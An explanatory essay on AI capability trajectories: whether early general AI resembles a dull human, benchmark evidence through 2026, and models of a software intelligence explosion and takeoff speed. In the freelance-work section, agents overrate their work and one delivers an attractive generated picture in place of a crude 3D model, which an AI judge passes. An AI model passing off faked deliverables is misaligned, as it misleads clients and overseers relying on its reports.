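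The list is not a fair sample of tasks either. People hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance. Nobody recorded how long calculators took to get from the level of the worst human at arithmetic to that of the best, because calculators overtook everyone almost at once. Leaving out such fast crossings makes crossings look slower than they usually are. But the list also leaves out every task at which machines are still stuck at the level of human beginners, which makes crossings look faster.

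An AI's weaker skills also slow its progress from the level of a stupid human to that of a genius. Chess programs were better than any human at spotting short tactical tricks long before they could beat the best players, who won by planning further ahead. The programs' overall ratings stayed within the human range until their weaker skills caught up. The same could easily happen with a general AI, which has many more skills that might lag behind.

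Alexander later found the chess and Go figures convincing. He suggested that human ability might cover a huge range, just as two kinds of whale can differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. If so, AI would take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced that range quickly, so he also worried that intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

### Language models since 2019

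Each program in the table did only one thing. Language models are a better test because they can be tried on nearly any task, and their makers improved them largely by making them bigger, much as Alexander had imagined.

On his preferred scale, the gap from chimp to village idiot is 30 points and the gap from village idiot to Einstein is 10, so at a steady rate of progress the second gap should take a third as long to cross as the first. One forum user made a similar calculation by treating GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly level with the chimp and GPT-4, from 2023, as already past the village idiot. The first gap then took four years, so a model at Einstein's level should have arrived about sixteen months later, in 2024, but no model released that year reached that level.

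In 2025 a social media user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the "tiny gap" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied publicly that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. His reply started a forum discussion about what he had admitted. One participant argued that the chart was really about the vast space above Einstein, which language models had not disproved. Another agreed and withdrew his criticism. Yudkowsky then joined in to say that the critic had understood him correctly, and that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

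He conceded only in part, pointing out that the stretch was about five years, still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject. He also thought that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

In an earlier interview he had said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He explained that he had found it easier to imagine a machine with all the human abilities than one with only some of them.

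Five years is much shorter than the half-century that chess took, but much longer than Bostrom's few moments or the month in Alexander's 2015 essay. The essay's example of a sudden takeoff is a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, by February 1.

If o1 is the village idiot instead of GPT-4, the stretch from chimp to village idiot lasted about five and a half years, and the calculation above puts the Einstein in the middle of 2026, not 2024. Moving one marker by eighteen months therefore moves the forecast by about two years. Neither date is very reliable, because the scores are invented and the comparison of GPT-2 to a chimp isn't based on a measurement.

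### Did fluency make the early models look cleverer than they were?

Yudkowsky's defenders mostly argue about the choice of marker. They think early language models wrote so fluently, and knew so much, that people placed them too high. A later editor's note in the *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that GPT-4 scored better than 89% of humans on the SAT, a college entrance test, and on two American law exams. By that measure it was well above average in 2023. But a model that has read much of the internet can often answer by adapting something it has seen, where a person would have to work the answer out. If GPT-4's reasoning was still below the village idiot's, the interval between village idiot and genius should be measured from a later date, which makes it shorter.

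One test is to compare how much people and machines learn from the same experience. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. Another commenter replied that this isn't conclusive, because developers have hardly tried to make programs learn from so few games. A program can play itself millions of times at almost no cost. Its network is also tiny compared with a brain, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

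Other defenders argue that progress would slow because of how language models are trained. The models learn by imitating what people have written, which includes far more ordinary writing than reasoning by geniuses. These defenders expect a model trained this way to reach an ordinary level quickly and then improve slowly, even if the distance from there to genius is small for a machine that learns differently. A critic in the same discussion saw no slowdown in the measurements, noting that the length of the tasks models could complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. Another participant pointed out that in 2025, only months after many people were calling language models incapable of reasoning, two systems built on them reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

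Some defenders go further and deny that today's models have general intelligence at all. If so, the models' slow progress is not evidence of how fast a real general intelligence would pass from idiot to Einstein. These defenders could be right, but their argument lets them dismiss any machine that lingers in the human range as the wrong kind, so only a sudden jump could ever count as a test. The reply about fluency is better because people can check it by giving old models problems unlike anything in their training and seeing which models an ordinary person would have beaten.

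## Did the first broadly capable systems resemble a stupid human?

Large language models were the first machines that could attempt almost any intellectual task, and they have had little in common with a stupid human. They write faster than anyone can type and draw on more knowledge than any one person has, yet they fail at things most children can do. In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the example of GPT-4, which could do better than the median candidate across twenty American exams for school students seeking university credit. It also lost at noughts and crosses and did not recognise that it had lost.

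That looks like uneven ability rather than slow thought or low ability throughout. But anyone can collect odd examples, so tests that researchers set in advance are better evidence.

### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten abilities, each worth ten points, which they took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The researchers adapted tests that psychologists give to people. For example, a model might have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards or recall the ending of a story from the day before.

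| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 comes closer than GPT-5 to being weak at everything, scoring below half marks in eight of the ten areas. But two of its four zeros are for vision and hearing, and they don't show stupidity, because the version tested could not take in images or sound. Its zero for reasoning about new problems is more telling, because it also scored eight out of ten for general knowledge, and very few people know that much but reason so poorly.

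Two years later, GPT-5 scored seven points for reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, planning and judging what other people know, but still failed the card-sorting test.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100% for someone highly proficient at all ten abilities. Most adults would score less than that, so GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean it was 57% as able as an ordinary adult. The total also depends on adding the scores, which lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give both models zero, because each scored zero on at least one ability.

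Developers try to use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. They make up for its lack of long-term memory by letting it keep a huge amount of text in view at once, and for its tendency to invent facts by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that keeping so much text in view takes a lot of computing power and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and that both workarounds can make a model look more general than it is.

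In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so anyone who wants a profile of newer models has to piece it together from other tests.

### Paid freelance work

The most demanding of those tests, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 whole projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated adverts, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

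An AI agent (a model with software that lets it carry out long tasks on a computer) gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so developers cannot train their models on them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The evaluators judged nearly half of the agents' work to be poor quality. Some of it looked like a child's drawing. In odder failures, agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, handed over empty or corrupt files, and drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes included making sound effects for a retro video game, designing logos, writing reports, and separating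 a singer's voice from the backing music.

Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for its successor in November. Part of the early rise came from better equipment. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. But scores still varied widely among models with this equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% to Fable 5's 15.8%, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project because it costs more to run.

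In the same month as the 41.3% result, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In Alexander's 2015 essay, a proof of this hypothesis was the sign that a toy AI had surpassed human intelligence within a month. When Alpöge released his proof, Anthropic's best public model still failed nearly three in five freelance jobs.

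No single person could do all these jobs, however. The freelancers who supplied them had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, each in their own speciality, and most adults could not design a ring in 3D software or animate an advert at all. An ordinary person working alone would probably score far below 41.3%. On this evidence, the 2026 models did not have low ability throughout, despite those failures.

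The index also leaves out some things that an unskilled person can often do, such as asking a client what the brief means, noticing that the client is annoyed, and remembering next month what went wrong. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

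### Do the models just need more time?

More time does not remove the models' mistakes, so they are not just slow thinkers. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, about twice as long as a professional took on the median project, and Fable 5 still failed 84% of them.

The pattern of failures is also evidence against the idea that the systems were like slow workers. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall as jobs took humans longer, and if anything rose slightly, whereas a slow worker should do best at short jobs. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

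GPT-5's low score for speed has a similar explanation. It got full marks for speed in reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but zero on seven other tests, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. Many of those involve images or sound, which it handled slowly. So its perception and movement were slow, but its thinking was quick by human standards, though it could take a long time to answer when set to reason at length. Newer models have improved here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes on an average task in a test of using computer programs, compared with 75 for the previous model, and succeeds more often.

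Extra time does help when the model gets feedback on its errors. The testers found that agents overrated their own work and rarely looked at it critically, so they added the second agent. GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023, when it did not notice that it had lost a game. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

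The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. Finding the faked picture required opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, and the judge had the same weaknesses as the agents.

### Why are the abilities so uneven?

One explanation uses psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is what someone has already learned, including practised methods, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something new. In people the two go together because everyone has limited study time and limited memory, so someone who knows a great deal probably learns quickly. A language model has read far more than a person could in a lifetime and retains much of it, so its knowledge is poor evidence of how well it can think.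 Yudkowsky's defenders made this argument about the early models.

GPT-4's scores fit this explanation almost perfectly, but later results fit it less well. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, directly tests the ability to work out something new, since players have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

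The change was also very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, a score of 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Some of the earlier weakness was a weakness of memory. A human player who kept forgetting why they had made their last move would look stupid too. GPT-5.6 had already beaten several commercial video games when it was doing badly at ARC's much simpler ones. OpenAI looked into why, and its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how much difference the test software made. The effect was larger for Astra. On its low setting for reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.0% with software that also preserves its reasoning from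 one move to the next.

The distinction between knowledge and new thinking can still hold after these results if another distinction is added. Some of its supporters separate adapting to a problem on the spot from learning over a longer period, and think models are relatively better at the first. People got through about nine ARC games in a 90-minute session, or around ten minutes per game. Astra's scores are therefore strong evidence about adapting over minutes, but almost no evidence about learning a job over several months.

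A second explanation is based on how companies train the models. A model first learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text. Developers then give it millions of problems whose answers a computer can mark, mainly in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. On this view, a model becomes very good at the kinds of problem it has practised and is much weaker at others. This would explain how Claude could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that Fable 5, itself a Claude model, produced a bathroom design that was not good enough for a client. Every line of a proof can be checked by computer in Lean, but there is not yet a reliable automatic test of whether a client will like a design.

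The same explanation covers long tasks. Most training problems are short, so a model that has to work for days is doing something it has never practised. Critics reply that people who had only done eight-hour school projects could still manage a year-long one, after a bad start, because they would learn as they went. A former philosophy teacher was less sure, having taught university students who struggled badly with their first long essays after writing only short ones. Both sides agree that a model needs far more examples than the few a person needs.

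Small errors also add up. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a five-step task 77% of the time and a fifty-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, those figures become 95% and 61%:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A modest gain in reliability could therefore produce a huge jump on long work, such as the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. But if this were the main cause, models should have done worse on the freelance projects that took people longest, and they did not. (Human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps a machine needs, so the arithmetic may still matter.)

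If the gaps exist because the models lack training on certain kinds of work, developers can close them one at a time, perhaps quickly, by adding that training. If the models are instead poor at learning, new gaps will keep appearing wherever the work is new. What happened with ARC-AGI-3 fits the first explanation, but it covers only one kind of problem, and a fairly well-defined one.

### Will the unevenness last?

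Barak expects this unevenness to persist after AGI arrives, possibly for longer than AGI takes to arrive. By AGI he means a system that can do most tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. He argues that a model's abilities grow roughly with the logarithm of the computing power behind it, so making it several times bigger brings only a modest improvement. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and compares the difference between them to that between a university student and a school student. Different skills also improve at different points as models grow. A model at "50% of human performance" is therefore better than people at some things and much worse at others, and making it bigger changes the mix without evening it out.

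Barak's second step has held up well, since models three years later are just as uneven, though in different areas. The growth rate in his first step now looks too low. He expected the computing power that a given large investment buys, including the effect of better algorithms, to grow tenfold every five to ten years. Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold growth every year, though their figure also counts rising investment. If Barak is right about the mixture of skills but underestimated the pace, the uneven period could be much shorter than he thought.

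Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and question whether a single scale makes sense. They call a mind with a humanlike pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "familiar intelligence", and one that combines superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make a "strange intelligence". A very stupid human is a familiar intelligence, but in their view AI is likely to be strange at every stage, so it would not pass through a stage where it resembled one.

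Their main argument is that two people could sensibly weight the kinds of task differently and so give the same mind very different scores. The same difficulty arose in ranking Kelly's squirrel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading much into IQ tests, on which language models already beat the average person. A good score may go with wider abilities in people, but nobody has shown that it does in machines.

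The 2026 models give them some support, because different systems can be hard to rank even when successive versions of one system are not. In a comparison by Anthropic, which also chose the tests, Astra beats Fable 5.1 on a test of software engineering (65.5% to 56.3%) but loses to it on a set of very hard academic questions (57.2% to 65.6%), so neither is simply the cleverer model. Fable 5.2, however, beats Fable 5.1 on every test in the comparison for which both have scores, from robotics to reading charts, so a single ranking works for those two.

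Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a blunder on an easy task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. That is true of a single blunder, but if no number of blunders counted against a system, nobody could ever show that it was not generally intelligent. Counting failures on tasks chosen beforehand, as the Remote Labor Index does, takes repeated failures into account without giving too much weight to any one of them.

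They also object that using humans as the standard is arbitrary, since apes have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. This is a fair objection to some definitions of AGI, but it has little force against the claim that the first strong AI will resemble a particular sort of human, because testing that claim requires comparing the two.

### Shane Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg, whose forecast of 2028 now refers to "minimal AGI", has come closest to a usable definition of the stupid human. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an AI-written profile drawn from his public statements, describes three levels. The first is minimal AGI, which no longer fails at mental tasks we would be surprised to see a person fail, a level the profile compares to that of a minimum-wage job. The second is full AGI, which can do everything human minds can do, including feats of genius such as inventing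 new physics. The third is superintelligence, which Legg admits he has tried several times to define rigorously and failed.

His standard separates two kinds of failure on the freelance projects. Fable 5 designed a ring with unprofessional-looking prongs, which would not be surprising from a person untrained as a jeweller. An empty file, or eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, would be surprising from almost anyone. A machine could fail most of the projects in the index and still be a minimal AGI, as long as none of its failures would be surprising from a person.

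By late 2025 Legg considered AI superhuman at languages and general knowledge but still weak at visual reasoning, perspective in images and continual learning (learning new things as it works and retaining them). He thinks engineers can fix all these weaknesses with better data, changes to the models' design and better algorithms. Astra would presumably still fail his standard, since by Forrester's account it loses what it has learned when a run ends, which would be surprising in a person.

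But a minimal AGI would not resemble a stupid human either. As with Kurzweil's Turing test, a machine qualifies only once its worst abilities are good enough, and by then its best ones will have improved further. Suppose, crudely, that a machine is ten times as good as an ordinary person at its best task and a quarter as good at its worst. If everything improves in proportion, its best will be at forty times the ordinary level when its worst reaches that level. Developers may narrow the gap by concentrating on the weaknesses, but the machine would be stupid overall only if they neglected or undid its strengths. Some of those who explain the unevenness by fluid intelligence also expect AI to be extremely superhuman in most fields by the time it learns as well as people do.

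### Has AGI already arrived?

Huang's announcement in September that AGI had arrived did not settle this dispute. He had made the claim before, as TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester.

Forrester's own argument for saying yes is that sceptics keep moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Forrester particularly accuses Marcus, who helped write the definition based on ten abilities but now prefers ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound to Forrester more like superintelligence. People have certainly moved the goalposts before. They considered chess a summit of human intelligence until machines mastered it.

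The charge does not explain the present disagreement very well, though. Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition almost a year before Astra, and a model with no long-term memory does not meet it, regardless of what Marcus now prefers. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize therefore calls Astra a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

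Forrester's 2025 definition of AGI requires software that pursues goals "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, yet its first stage of AGI needs only one domain. Forrester judges that Astra barely meets the standard on two of the three abilities. It calls collaboration the weak one, because models do not negotiate trade-offs or build up shared understanding as a colleague does. Under the original definition, that weakness is a reason to call Astra nearly AGI.

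Google DeepMind's researchers are stricter. Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the paper by Morris and colleagues rated existing systems "Emerging" rather than "Competent". The company's head, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Frontier Voices describes his proposed test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Hassabis also wants consistent performance, and complains that current systems can win gold at the mathematics olympiad and then get simple arithmetic wrong when someone rephrases the question.

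The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence on Hassabis's first demand, since the problem had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. But Alpöge guided the work and Claude could draw on modern mathematics, so it was a different and easier test than his. The proof has no bearing on his demand for consistency. An ordinary person could meet Legg's standard and still fail Hassabis's, since nearly everyone alive would fail to discover general relativity. No model has yet been shown to meet either standard.

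The sceptics largely agree that continual learning is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues, Legg and Hassabis all name it, and Forrester, who takes the other side, lists it as a limit on what Astra can do. If a developer solves it, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to raise their score by up to ten points, and Legg would lose one of his main reasons for withholding the name, but Hassabis's physics requirement would still be unmet.

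## What would decide how fast a weak system becomes a strong one?

Chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range, and people did all the work of improving them. A general AI could do some of the work of improving itself, which is the main reason to think it might cross that range much faster.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

Irving John Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

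Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument also doesn't establish how fast the improvements would come. If each new design took ten years to build, even large improvements would add up slowly.

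Good assumed that an intelligence explosion would start with a machine already far beyond every human. An AI could start one with much less ability, since it would only have to be good at AI research. But a machine that resembled a very stupid human in every ability could not start one, because even most clever people cannot do AI research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the question as a ratio:

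rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty

Nick Bostrom describes a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it, which he calls "optimization power", divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls "recalcitrance". Once an AI does the research, its own ability becomes part of the effort. If the difficulty stays the same, each gain in ability speeds up the next one and ability grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, the extra effort only keeps the rate of improvement steady. The formula is nearly true by definition, since nobody can measure the difficulty without seeing how much improvement a given effort brings. Using it to make a forecast requires knowing how quickly the difficulty rises.

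### A model with one number

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, uses a model from economists who study how research leads to new technology. It applies the model to a world where AI does all the AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, so AI can improve only through better software. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

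They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks and progress speeds up, but if it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows down.

The model reduces this to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many AIs share the work, so:

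time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace that human researchers were achieving.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | about 20 months | 8 days |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 6 months |
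| 0.5 | Twice as long | about 510 years | 256 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Progress that eventually fades can still be quick at first. Eth and Davidson think the first doubling after full automation might take only a month or two, because so many AIs would be working on it. If it took one month and r were 0.7, software would become about 30 times more efficient in a little under a year. They compare this to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which includes gains from more and better chips.

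At r = 2, the model also implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which cannot happen. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how many doublings are possible before then. The basic model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments and the time it takes to train a new AI.

The simple version of the model has a more basic gap. It counts copies of a machine, which are no cleverer than the original, so it doesn't explain how a weak system becomes a strong one. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He still considers it a useful lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that brought faster progress. But this assumes they are good enough to do the research, and if they aren't, even a thousand copies might never finish a paper.

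### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r with AI doing all the research. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew.

Eth and Davidson rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In computer vision, software efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for effort, and its middle estimate for r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 12 years at the bottom of that range and about 18 months at the top.

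Epoch's middle estimates for other kinds of software vary even more. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a common type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson think these estimates are less relevant to leading AI systems than the one for vision.

Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates for Epoch in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), this time using the number of published papers. Their middle estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Language models are the only one of the three whose 90% range, from about 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

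Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in these numbers. Counting papers about language misses ideas from elsewhere, such as a design feature that language models took from computer vision. If research outside the field grew more slowly than research inside it, this omission makes r look too low. Estimates of r may also be too high. Computing power was growing quickly over the same period, and some software improvements work well only on very large models, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on extra chips.

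Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how soon AI progress would speed up. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the figures for the three fields and assumed an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. On those assumptions, after about 17 months of full automation, AI progress would be ten times faster, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

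One of the averages they used implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Economists normally assume the pace less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months.

The agreement between these papers is less impressive than it looks because Eth and Davidson are co-authors of the 2026 paper and all three publications depend heavily on Epoch's data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examined an earlier study from the same line of work and concluded that returns high enough for runaway growth were plausible but the evidence was inconclusive. That conclusion still seems right.

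More elaborate simulations do not solve the problem of poor data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds a separate figure for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. One reader of the paper complained that half the inputs to an important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI labs.

### Computing power and training time

AI researchers usually have to train and test a model to find out whether an idea works. A million AI researchers with the chips that a thousand people use today might spend most of their time waiting.

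Ho and Whitfill estimate, based on company spending, that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to AI research and labour about one third. If AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, only a third of the input grows. Under a standard formula for combining the two, this divides r by three. Their highest middle estimate then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the others are lower still, so progress does not explode in this case.

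That formula still lets enough labour make up for any shortage of chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a stricter one that economists also use. With labour L and computing power C both set to 1 today, and given equal weight, it is:

pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and a negative ρ means that a shortage of chips eventually limits progress. If L grows without limit while C stays at 1, the first term vanishes and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most 32 times faster.

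A thirtyfold speedup would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. The limit also varies widely with ρ, from 4 if ρ is −0.5 to 1,024 if ρ is −0.1, and Epoch has acknowledged that there is no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

In the discussion of Davidson's article, one reader pointed out that the amount of computing power per researcher has already changed enormously without either one halting progress. Davidson found this persuasive and moved towards a ρ closer to zero. He thought the point was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because the number of such experiments they can run has not grown in the same way. Chan and colleagues also think the main uncertainty is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. But researchers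 can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so.

Ho and Whitfill recommend testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much progress they make. People would learn more from that experiment than from another analysis of old papers.

Training time is a separate limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and an AI cannot use its successor's abilities until the successor exists. In the example with r = 2, suppose each new model doubles efficiency once and no model takes less than three months. Ten doublings then take about 34 months, compared with 20 without that minimum.

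Ord proves a more general result about "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI to the better one it helps to build. If generation time has a minimum, ability cannot become infinite on a finite date, however much each new model improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each new model could be a bigger improvement than the one before. Developers can also shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. So training time rules out the most extreme mathematical results, but not an explosion over two or three years.

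### The case for slow progress

In the 2014 post *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, jpaulson contrasted self-improvement with compound interest. Savings earn interest automatically, but an AI has to keep finding new ideas after the easy ones run out.

In the later model's terms, jpaulson was claiming that r is below 1. A commenter replied that a cleverer AI also finds more ideas easy, so the question is whether it gains easy ideas faster than it uses them up. The commenter saw no obvious answer. Jpaulson thought it very unlikely that the AI could keep up, which now looks overconfident, since most estimates of r are above 1 before allowing for scarce chips. But allowing for them could easily bring r below 1, as jpaulson claimed.

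Robin Hanson expects slow progress for a different reason. He sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills and tools, which many people improve a little at a time. He thinks improving a machine at one skill doesn't help it much with the rest, so no single program can quickly get far ahead of all the others. Scott Alexander describes Hanson's 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made others possible over decades and no single moment was decisive.

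Language models are the best evidence against Hanson's view. Companies trained them mainly to predict text, and the models got better at translation, law exams and programming at the same time. Learning seems to be a skill that improves many others. Hanson's view still explains why the models remain uneven, and why getting better at programming has not given them equally good judgement about a client's bathroom.

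The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano stated the gradual view as a testable forecast. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so everyone, including governments, would notice something extraordinary before growth reached 100% a year.

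Christiano mainly argues that AI will improve in small steps. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and companies will already be using the mediocre one. His "slow" takeoff would still take only years, and according to Alexander, he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress can have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 at the same rate changes everything. Yudkowsky also argued that regulators could delay useful products such as self-driving cars for years, so economic output might hardly grow before AI became extremely powerful.

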